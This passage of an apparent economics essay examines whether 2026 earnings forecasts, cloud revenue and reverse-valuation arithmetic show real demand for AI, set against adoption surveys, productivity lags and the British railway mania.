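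Revisions can still come before AI use. A cloud company decides to expand and orders chips, the chip maker raises its guidance, and analysts raise their forecasts. The cloud company then has to receive the chips, install them and find power for them before anyone can run a model on them. The revision comes after the decision to buy but may come a year before any customer benefits. It is best treated as early evidence of the amount of AI computing that companies plan to supply, and as much weaker evidence of the amount people will use.

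Even spending plans can change for reasons unrelated to demand. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity, Fitzgerald reported.

### One company's cost is another's profit

Accounting rules allow total profits to rise during a building boom even if nobody uses what the companies build. When a cloud company buys chips, the chip maker counts the sale as revenue immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects the chips to last, recording a share each year as depreciation.

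Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $12 billion that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make, and expects them to last six years. Before tax, the chip maker earns $8 billion in the first year, while the cloud company's profit falls by $2 billion in depreciation, so together they report $6 billion more profit. In each of the next five years, the cloud company still has $2 billion of depreciation, and the chip maker earns nothing unless it sells more chips.

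If the chips earn no revenue from customers, the two companies' combined profit changes as follows:

| Year | One purchase, in year 1 | The same purchase every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +$6 billion | +$6 billion |
| 2 | −$2 billion | +$4 billion |
| 3 | −$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| 4 | −$2 billion | $0 |
| 5 | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 6 | −$2 billion | −$4 billion |

Over six years, a single purchase loses $4 billion, the cost of making the chips. But an analyst who adds up the forecasts for the first year would see profits rising strongly. The lag can be even longer in practice, because companies normally start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use, so chips waiting for a building or a power connection add no expense yet.

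The right-hand column matters more for the AI boom. Capex there never falls, but combined profit shrinks every year as depreciation builds up. For combined profit to keep rising, the cloud company must buy more chips each year or its customers must pay enough for AI. We can't tell from strong profit growth early in a boom which of these will happen.

S&P Global (2026) reported that after the results for the last quarter of 2025, analysts raised their 2026 profit forecasts for Alphabet but cut them for Amazon, where they saw rising costs and weaker margins outside the cloud business. Alphabet's forecast for cloud revenue had also risen sharply. An investor interested in AI demand would learn more from that revision than from changes to either company's earnings per share.

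### Suppliers that fund their customers

A supplier can also help pay for its own sales. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker's revenue rises by $10 billion, but it has in effect exchanged chips for shares in the laboratory. This may be an excellent trade if the laboratory prospers. The order is evidence that the supplier believes in the laboratory, but it is not yet evidence that the laboratory's users will pay.

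*Hyperscalers Plan $700B Data Center Spending Surge in 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia as trading $100 billion of chips for stakes in other companies, and Oracle as having a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing for five years from 2027. Any part of such deals that depends on an AI laboratory raising more money may never turn into sales.

A company's investments in its customers can directly affect its reported profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion, but $37.7 billion of it came from gains on shares it had not sold, mainly its stake in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to using up to a million of Alphabet's chips. Anthropic's success thus raised both Alphabet's expected sales and its reported profit, so an analyst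 who treated these as separate pieces of good news about AI would have counted the same news twice.

Supplier financing does not explain the whole boom. In the year to its August report, Nvidia's sales grew 102% to hyperscalers and 138% to other customers. Yardeni took this as a sign that demand was spreading to start-ups, governments and ordinary companies. Spending by ordinary companies from their own profits is good evidence of demand, but spending by start-ups is weaker evidence because some of their money comes from their suppliers.

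### When shortages raise profits

Analysts can also raise earnings forecasts because product prices rise. Data centres need large amounts of memory chips, and in early 2026 manufacturers could not make enough. Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for DRAM, the main kind of working memory, rose about 95% in the first quarter, and that the research firm TrendForce expected a further 58% to 63% in the second. Together those increases would roughly triple the price in six months.

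EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026) reports that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, had revenue of $54.2 billion in the quarter to early September, up from $11.3 billion a year earlier. Its net income rose from $3.2 billion to $37.7 billion. The difference between the two, which is mostly production costs and tax, only about doubled, from $8.1 billion to $16.5 billion. Higher prices probably brought in most of the extra revenue, because costs should have grown much more if Micron had shipped nearly five times as many chips.

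In October FactSet estimated S&P 500 earnings growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 29.0%, or 20.0% without Micron and Nvidia. The data company LSEG estimated total growth at 30.7% and attributed 5.8 percentage points of it to Micron alone. Growth was also higher because Meta, Boeing and other companies had taken large one-off charges in 2025, which reduced the earnings used for comparison. Even without Micron and Nvidia, growth of 20% is very high, so the AI boom in chips explains much of the acceleration but not all of the growth.

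The same shortage raised the hyperscalers' spending plans. In spring 2026 Microsoft announced a capex budget of $190 billion, when analysts had expected $152 billion on average. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of the budget to higher prices for memory and other components. If analysts had not anticipated any of these price increases, they explain about two-thirds of the $38 billion forecast error. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) found that shortages, especially of memory, were forcing companies to raise their spending plans.

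Higher prices explain much less of the longer-range error. Microsoft's $25 billion was about 13% of its budget. If the same fraction applied to all four companies in Fitzgerald's count, higher prices would account for about $95 billion of their 2026 spending. That is less than a quarter of the gap between their total spending and the $314 billion forecast. This is a rough estimate, and memory prices may have added more later in the year. But the companies seem to have spent most of the extra money on more equipment, or more powerful equipment, than analysts had expected.

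When prices are changing this fast, shipment volumes matter as well as spending. The four largest spenders planned to raise capex by 77%, but TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in worldwide server shipments from 20% to 13% because manufacturers lacked small components such as power-control chips. This comparison understates the growth in AI computing, because AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones and do far more computation. It still shows that spending, computing capacity and use can grow at very different rates.

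### Orders and profits are still evidence

Defenders of earnings revisions can reply that shortages raise prices because buyers want more than manufacturers can supply. On this view, a forecast that follows orders is better evidence than one that precedes them, because buyers have already signed contracts. MarketWatch's *Corporate America has never been this upbeat about future profits* (2026) reports that in September 2026, before third-quarter reporting season, 72 S&P 500 companies, 44 of them in technology, had issued profit guidance above analysts' estimates. That total was the highest since FactSet began counting about 20 years ago.

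Cloud revenue supports the reply better than chip sales do, because cloud customers pay for computing that is already installed. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue grew 63% to $20 billion, Amazon's cloud business grew 28%, and Microsoft's AI revenue passed a yearly rate of $37 billion. Microsoft said it would remain short of computing capacity for the rest of the year. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported that strong growth continued in the autumn.

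Customers had also signed contracts for future work worth $460 billion with Google's cloud business, $364 billion with Amazon's and $625 billion with Microsoft's. These backlogs are weaker evidence than current revenue. Anthropic, for example, agreed to buy $100 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years, but it can pay only if its own customers or investors supply the money. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Barron's that the rising revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI already shows that people will pay for AI.

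The reply is right about deployment. Idle data centres could not have produced 63% growth in cloud revenue, and an investor who doubted in early 2026 that demand was growing would have been wrong. But the evidence for this is the cloud sales and the contracts. A profit forecast that an analyst raises after reading them adds little, and may mislead because it also reflects memory prices, paper gains and postponed costs. Whether the revenue will repay the spending is a separate question.

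### The "earnings bubble" debate of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the speed of the revisions had become a worry. In early July analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow 25% in the coming year, according to The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of ‘earnings bubble’* (2026). Their forecasts for the following year had risen nearly 20% in six months, the biggest increase since 2021, according to 环球市场播报's *华尔街盈利预期持续飙升，市场担忧出现 “盈利泡沫”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The 2026 revisions followed several years of growth, but Ben Inker of the investment firm GMO said in that report that forecasts had previously risen so fast only in recoveries from a crisis.

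In an earnings bubble, unlike an ordinary share bubble, share prices look reasonable compared with profits, but the profits themselves are unsustainably high. *华尔街分析师警告：美股正形成“双重泡沫”，一旦破裂或引发30%-50%暴跌* (赵, 2026) reports Berezin's example of American banks and housebuilders before the 2008 crisis, whose shares had low price-earnings ratios just before their profits collapsed. Berezin classed chip making with shipping and mining as a boom-and-bust industry. If that is right, the fall in the S&P 500's forward P/E during 2026 is not reassuring, because the ratio falls when investors suspect that forecasts are too high.

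Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, analysts at the brokerage Panmure Liberum, calculated that S&P 500 earnings were growing 1.8 standard deviations faster than their long-term trend. They expected growth to return to normal as hyperscalers took on more data centres and their costs. Klement conceded that such periods often last longer than investors expect and that this one could go on for years, which makes the undated forecast hard to test.

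In August, Goldman Sachs strategist Peter Oppenheimer wrote that there "may be an earnings bubble" in technology. In September, another Goldman team, led by Ben Snider, called such fears overblown and predicted profit growth of 19% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, according to International Business Times' *There Is Talk In The Markets About An 'Earnings Bubble.'* (2026). Even Snider's team expected the boost from AI investment to start fading in 2027 while capex kept rising. The depreciation example suggests the same, because suppliers' profits grow only if their customers spend more than they did the year before.

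When investors sold chip shares heavily in mid-October, analysts still expected earnings at AI-related companies worldwide to grow by nearly 100% in 2026, 30% in 2027 and about 22% in 2028, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in IANS's *Consensus earnings growth for AI stocks to plunge sharply* (2026). The revisions therefore gave no warning of the sell-off, which IANS attributed to doubts about the AI boom and worries about debt. It is too early to know whether the share prices or the profit forecasts will be the better guide.

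Third-quarter results then beat forecasts by 2.7%, well below the five-year average of 7.5%, MarketWatch reported. The smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean that demand for AI was weakening. Of the companies that had reported by early November, 84% had beaten their estimates, more than the ten-year average, and so many had raised their guidance beforehand that much of the good news was already in the forecasts. When companies announce good news early, revisions get larger and surprises get smaller, even if demand is the same.

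*Prognosen rauf statt runter* (2026), a German report from early December, says analysts also raised their fourth-quarter forecasts during October and November, when they usually cut them. For 2027 they expected S&P 500 companies to earn $427.70 a share, 16.5% more than the $367.07 that FactSet gave for 2026. MarketWatch noted that year-ahead forecasts had been too high in 16 of the past 25 years. If the 2027 forecast is too high by the average 5.9%, companies will earn about $404 a share, 10% more than in 2026.

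The most recent error, however, was an underestimate. At the end of 2025 analysts expected earnings of $311.30 a share for 2026. The latest figure, which still includes estimates for the fourth quarter, is about 18% higher, a gap three times the size of the average error. Analysts may have responded by raising their 2027 forecasts enough, or too much.

An earnings miss in 2027 would not necessarily mean that people wanted less AI. If memory makers build enough factories to end the shortage, prices will fall and so will Micron's profits, perhaps by a lot. Analysts would then be cutting their forecasts even though AI was becoming cheaper to run and data-centre companies could buy more computing with the same money.

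## How much AI revenue do current prices and spending require?

Reverse valuation calculates how much revenue a company would need to justify its stock price or its spending. Valuation usually works in the other direction, estimating a price from expected revenue. Investors can compare the result, which isn't a forecast, with actual AI revenue.

### From a year's spending to the sales it needs

*An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend nearly $800 billion on capex in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Capex forecasts have been much too low in this boom, so actual spending may be higher.

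Suppose these companies spend $1 trillion in one year on equipment that works for five years and is then worthless, and investors require 10% a year. Ignoring tax, the equipment has to bring in as much cash each year as the repayment on a five-year loan at 10%:

cash needed each year = I × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here I is the investment, r is the required return and n is the life of the equipment in years. The result is about $264 billion a year. Of that, $200 billion repays the investment, and the other $64 billion pays investors for the wait and the risk.

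Revenue has to be larger than that, because some of it goes to electricity, staff and repairs. If the cash margin (the fraction of revenue left after running costs but before depreciation) is 60%, the companies need about $440 billion of revenue a year for five years.

That pays for one year's spending. If the companies spend another $1 trillion the next year, they have two sets of equipment to pay for and need $880 billion. If they keep spending at that rate, they have five sets from the fifth year on and need about $2.2 trillion a year. The requirement then stops rising because each new set replaces the oldest one.

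The table shows the yearly revenue needed from the fifth year under other assumptions:

| Cash margin | 5% required return | 10% | 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $2.9 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 60% | $1.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 70% | $1.6 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

Investors often argue about how long AI chips last, but chip life affects when companies need the revenue more than how much they need in total. If chips last three years, each year's spending requires $670 billion in annual revenue. Only three years' worth of chips would be in use at once, so the total would still be $2.0 trillion a year, but companies would need it two years sooner.

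Buildings last longer than chips, which at first lowers the annual revenue required. Suppose, for illustration, that $400 billion of each trillion spent goes to buildings and power connections that last 20 years. One year's spending then requires about $340 billion of revenue a year instead of $440 billion, and five years' spending requires $1.7 trillion a year. If construction continued at that pace, the requirement would eventually rise to $2.9 trillion a year, because the companies would be paying for 20 years' worth of buildings at once. They would more likely stop building at some point and put new chips in existing buildings.

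Not all of this has to come from AI sales. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If they would have spent that much each year anyway, the AI part of the requirement falls to about $1.9 trillion. Meta also uses its data centres to sell more advertising, and a company that cuts its own costs with AI gains cash without more sales.

Even so, the amounts are large compared with the economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts the data-centre buildout at about 2.5% of American GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That implies a GDP of about $34 trillion, so $2.2 trillion of revenue would equal 6.5% of it, although the companies sell worldwide. A projection in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) puts spending even higher, at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages $1.3 trillion a year and would require about $2.8 trillion of annual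 revenue on the same assumptions.

### LPL's calculation for the cloud

In *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (July 2026), Shipp and Beale, two analysts at the investment firm LPL, did a similar calculation in the opposite direction. They took analysts' consensus forecasts for three cloud businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, and worked out the return those forecasts imply, defined as a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the value of the equipment and buildings. In 2025 the three businesses had combined revenue of about $278 billion, including an estimate for Azure, and earned a return of 16.7%.

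Shipp and Beale then changed the assumptions. The 2030 revenue in this table follows from their growth rates:

| Scenario | Revenue growth a year, 2025–2030 | Revenue in 2030 | Return in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | 34% | $1.2 trillion | 17.1% |
| Same sales, more efficient spending | 34% | $1.2 trillion | 22.9% |
| Weaker demand, companies cut spending | 22% | $750 billion | 8.7% |
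| Weaker demand, spending stays high | 17.8% | $630 billion | 4.7% |

In the third scenario, which Shipp and Beale consider realistic, cloud revenue reaches 2.7 times its 2025 level and shareholders may still be disappointed.

The consensus case fits the simpler example fairly well. It implies cloud capex of about $410 billion in 2026, rising to about $610 billion in 2030. At an average of $500 billion a year, the five-year method gives required revenue of $1.1 trillion, close to the consensus revenue of $1.2 trillion. The consensus also supports a cash margin of around 60%, since adding depreciation back to operating profit gives a margin of about 48% for 2025 and 67% for 2030.

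But LPL's calculation doesn't use share prices. It shows what analysts expect and whether the spending would be profitable if they are right. Investors may have priced in different expectations.

### What a share price requires

Amazon's share price also reflects its retail and advertising businesses, so an AI laboratory is a clearer example. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first-day closing price of just over $97.

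Suppose shareholders require 10% a year, receive nothing for five years, and then own a company worth M times its yearly profit. If the company keeps a fraction q of its revenue as profit after tax, then

revenue needed in year five = V × (1 + r)⁵/(M × q)

where V is today's value. With M at 25 and q at 25%, Anthropic would need profit of about $113 billion and revenue of about $450 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so sales would have to grow by 46% a year for five years. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). On the same assumptions it would need about $320 billion, eight times its current rate.

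These figures are much less certain than those for capex, because nobody knows what multiple investors will pay in 2031. Anthropic needs $750 billion of revenue at 15 times profit and $280 billion at 40 times. If it issues more shares to pay for data centres, it will need still more revenue to support the value of each existing share.

A price is also an average over possible futures. A one-in-four chance of $1.8 trillion in revenue, and otherwise none, would justify the same $97 price as a guaranteed $450 billion. Investors who paid $97 may have thought Anthropic would probably fall short of $450 billion, so a shortfall wouldn't by itself prove that they had misjudged the technology.

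### What the cloud companies reported in October

Cloud revenue grew very fast in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon (2026) reported 39.3% growth at AWS. Azure grew 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its revenue is $133 billion a year, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year |
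| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Azure | about $33 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Total | about $110 billion | about 56% |

Annualized revenue totals about $440 billion. Much of it pays for older equipment and ordinary computing, so comparing it with the revenue that a single trillion-dollar year of capex needs is misleading, even though the two amounts happen to be equal. It makes more sense to compare the growth in revenue with the spending just before it.

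Shipp and Beale estimate that cloud capex was about $215 billion in 2025, or 75% to 80% of cloud revenue. If each dollar spent has to bring in 44 cents of yearly revenue, the three businesses needed about $95 billion of extra revenue. They added about $157 billion, so by this rough test their sales have kept up with their spending so far.

The test is somewhat too favorable to AI, because some of the growth had nothing to do with AI and some of Google's came from hardware. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales of systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips, were "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Like Nvidia's sales, these hardware sales are evidence of planned use.

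The next year will be harder. If cloud capex is $410 billion in 2026, the three businesses will need about $180 billion of extra revenue, which is 41% growth from the current rate. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors he expects AWS to grow 40% in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would take growth of 40% a year, but reaching it in ten would take only 18%, and at that slower rate the spending might not pay off.

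Signed contracts give some support to Jassy's forecast. AWS had an order backlog of $578 billion, according to its earnings call (鲍, 2026), up from $364 billion earlier in the year. That is about three years of sales at the current rate, provided the customers can pay. The cloud companies have also made commitments, including $1.08 trillion in Alphabet's quarterly filing that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

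Share prices sometimes fell despite strong cloud growth. Chittum reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the company announced that cloud revenue had doubled, because total revenue and profit missed forecasts and search growth had slowed to 12%. Amazon's shares fell about 7% in late trading. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports an operating profit of $17.8 billion for AWS, but over twelve months Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in.

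### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent laboratories, sell AI directly to the people and firms that use it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from its filing, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports OpenAI's operating loss.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
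| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times ($1.4 billion) | almost 3 times |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 51% instead of 47%, so Anthropic's revenue growth understates the growth in use.

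Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in the $895.4 billion.

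According to Landymore, OpenAI said in October that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Annualised revenue scales a short recent period up to a full year, so it depends heavily on the period chosen and on what the company counts. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, which is also below the October figure.

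The laboratories' $27 billion and the cloud companies' $110 billion can't simply be added together, because some of the same money is in both figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) explains that laboratories buy or lease much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing, adding the two payments gives $160, although the law firm spent only $100 on AI. The $100 is the right figure for judging how much customers will pay for AI, while Amazon's $60 is the one to use when judging whether its data centres pay for themselves.

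Some of the cloud companies' revenue also comes from the laboratories' investors rather than the laboratories' customers. The two laboratories' operating losses totaled about $11.5 billion, though some of Anthropic's loss wasn't cash. Even if the full amount had gone to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, it would have been only about a tenth of their revenue. Smaller AI companies also spend investors' money, so the total is unknown, but it would have to be several times larger for investors to be funding most of the cloud business.

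### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% said yes in the survey for the period ending October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The figure for the period ending November 1 was 25.0%.

Changes in the question make longer comparisons unreliable. When the survey began in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).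 The second change seems to have made little difference so far.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they measure different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion of revenue. Ramp, which processes companies' payments, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only a sample of firms whose transactions Ramp can see.

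The Census figure has the opposite bias as a guide to revenue, because it counts a corner shop and a bank equally. Willison found that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

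Most of this use is still shallow. In the same survey, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

### Why productivity can lag behind

Furman, a Harvard economist who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has raised productivity slightly, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. Almost all of that increase comes from spending rather than from using AI.

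Other evidence is similar. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that AI's effect on productivity has been small and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before AI spread. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The main exception is a Federal Reserve survey, described in *Census Bureau: AI takes a bigger role in business*, in which 71% of small firms that used AI reported higher productivity. The question was only whether productivity had risen, so a small time saving would have counted.

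Revenue can grow twelvefold at one laboratory while national productivity barely moves, for ordinary reasons. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with AI, and its payments count as AI revenue whether or not the drafts are good. Use can also grow much faster than revenue when prices fall, as it did on OpenRouter after DeepSeek released R1.

Firms also need time to reorganise. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles orders. Output falls by about 5% with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls too, although the firm is building something useful. If the new process later raises output by 10%, productivity dips and then rises above where it started, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

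Furman, interviewed in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not used it at scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10% of firms gain 8%, 20% lose 2% and the rest don't change, average productivity rises by only 0.4%. If the 20% then learn to use AI as well as the top 10% and also gain 8%, the average gain reaches 2.4%, even if AI itself doesn't improve. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that there had been no AI miracle and that productivity growth had slowed in 2026.

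### A normal lag or too much hope?

In one reading, the gap between required and actual revenue is normal halfway through a successful buildout, because companies have to pay for data centres before they can sell anything from them. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Anthropic's high bill for short-notice computing suggests the same. Firms have also adopted AI about as fast as they planned to. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% of firms expected to be using it within six months, and by late July 21.8% were. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that adoption in the first half of 2025 had also matched firms' plans.

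But firms expect much less from AI than investors do. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Across the American economy, that would be worth about $470 billion a year. If American customers supplied half of the $2.2 trillion that continued spending requires, they would pay $1.1 trillion a year, more than twice that gain. Consumers would pay part of it, but firms won't keep paying more for AI than it is worth to them. On this reading, investors and AI companies are counting on benefits that most customers don't foresee.

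The executives may well be wrong, because the survey dates from early 2026 and models have improved a lot since then. Furman expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If AI caused all of that increase, the gain after five years would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, enough to cover the $1.1 trillion. But customers would have to pay nearly two-thirds of their gain to their suppliers, which seems a lot when laboratories are already cutting prices.

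The evidence so far fits a lag better for the cloud business and excess expectation better for the economy as a whole. Four sets of figures should help to tell them apart:

- **Extra cloud revenue for each dollar of the previous year's capex.** It was about 73 cents for 2025's spending, by the rough test above, and needs to stay above about 44 cents. One weak year could mean that buildings were late. Two would be hard to explain that way.
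- **The laboratories' losses compared with their revenue.** Anthropic and OpenAI together lost about 42 cents for each dollar of sales in the third quarter. If demand is sound, this should shrink while sales grow.
- **The rent for older chips.** High rents suggest that customers want more computing than companies can supply. Falling rents could mean a glut or just better new chips, so investors would also need to know how many of the old ones stand idle.
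- **Productivity in the industries that use AI most.** *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. If reorganisation is the cause of the delay, these firms should pull ahead of the rest first.

The last of these will probably take the longest to become clear. The executives' three-year forecasts run to early 2029. By then, if the projections Ma reported are right, the five largest spenders will have put another $2 trillion into data centres.

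## How well did markets judge earlier technologies?

We know how older technologies turned out, whereas we can't yet say whether AI will repay the money investors are putting into it. For each older technology, we can ask whether share prices or profit forecasts rose before most people used it, whether use then grew as promised, whether early shareholders made money, and whether the crash meant that the technology had failed. Railways, radio and the internet all succeeded as technologies. The comparison should also include fuel cells and consumer 3D printers, because shares in those industries soared but the promised customers did not arrive on time.

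### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for almost all of Britain's railways, but a company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament approved each year therefore shows how keen investors were. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), it rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 in 1850. Building took years, so spending didn't peak until 1847, at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million.

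Railway shares had peaked two years earlier. The table uses figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Total revenue is mileage multiplied by revenue per mile.

| | 1845 | 1849 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share index | 167.9 (summer) | 60.5 (end of year) | −64% |
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 5,996 | +136% |
| Revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,100 | −39% |
| Total revenue | £8.8 million | £12.6 million | +43% |

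British railway shares fell while the network grew, as American railway shares did in the 1850s. The British index fell because new lines cost too much and carried too little traffic. Promoters had typically promised that a line would cost £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year before running expenses, or 10% of its cost. Actual costs were 50% to 100% higher, and the new lines seem to have earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5% to 5% of the actual cost. The East Anglian Railway's promoters expected revenue of 12% of construction costs, but in 1855, after years of service, the railway was earning less than 4%.

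Odlyzko argues that investors could have known better. In the 1830s, promoters used "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already travelling along a route, and the resulting revenue estimates for six prominent railways were remarkably accurate. A rough calculation would also have raised doubts in the 1840s. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847. If every mile had earned the promised £2,000 a year, annual railway revenue would have risen by £18.8 million. The whole network had earned £7.3 million in 1844. By 1851, companies had built about half as many new miles as Parliament had approved, and total revenue was £15.3 million.

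Investors had a reason to ignore such sums, because an earlier railway boom had paid off. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but the lines that investors had funded opened over the following years and made money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) treats that boom as a counterexample to the idea that manias always end badly for investors. The people who had called railways a swindle in the 1830s looked foolish by 1844, which made the next warnings easier to dismiss. Railway speculators in the same country were ruined ten years after the first boom.

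Historians disagree about who lost money in the British Railway Mania. Odlyzko describes most of the losers as new to the share market. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used extensive investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Share prices also followed dividends fairly closely, so investors may have been short-sighted rather than deluded, judging companies by their current dividends and neglecting what would happen once the new lines opened. Either way, prices were a poor forecast of revenue three or four years ahead.

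Campbell and Turner's *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* found little support for a rational explanation either. It tested whether railway shares fell because wide adoption had made their risk impossible to avoid, as Pástor and Veronesi proposed for American railways.

Accounting practices made the fall in returns harder to see. Shares issued to fund a branch usually earned nothing until the whole branch was open. A company with 100 miles of track that had opened 150 miles of a 200-mile expansion could therefore count the revenue from all 250 miles but pay dividends on the capital for only 150. Shareholders sometimes approved this openly. Companies that build data centres today get a similar, legal benefit when they delay depreciation on chips that are not yet in use. Newspapers later blamed the railway losses on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the industry's most powerful figure, who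 had falsified accounts. Odlyzko thinks blaming fraud let investors avoid the simpler explanation that railways had overbuilt, since honest railways that overbuilt lost money too.

### Patents and radio in the 1920s

Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, measured how the stock market valued American companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents significantly more in the 1920s than in the 1910s and responded to the quality of the inventions. Innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. The crash of 1929 was not a judgement on technology, because investors did not mark patents down much relative to factories and machines when prices collapsed.

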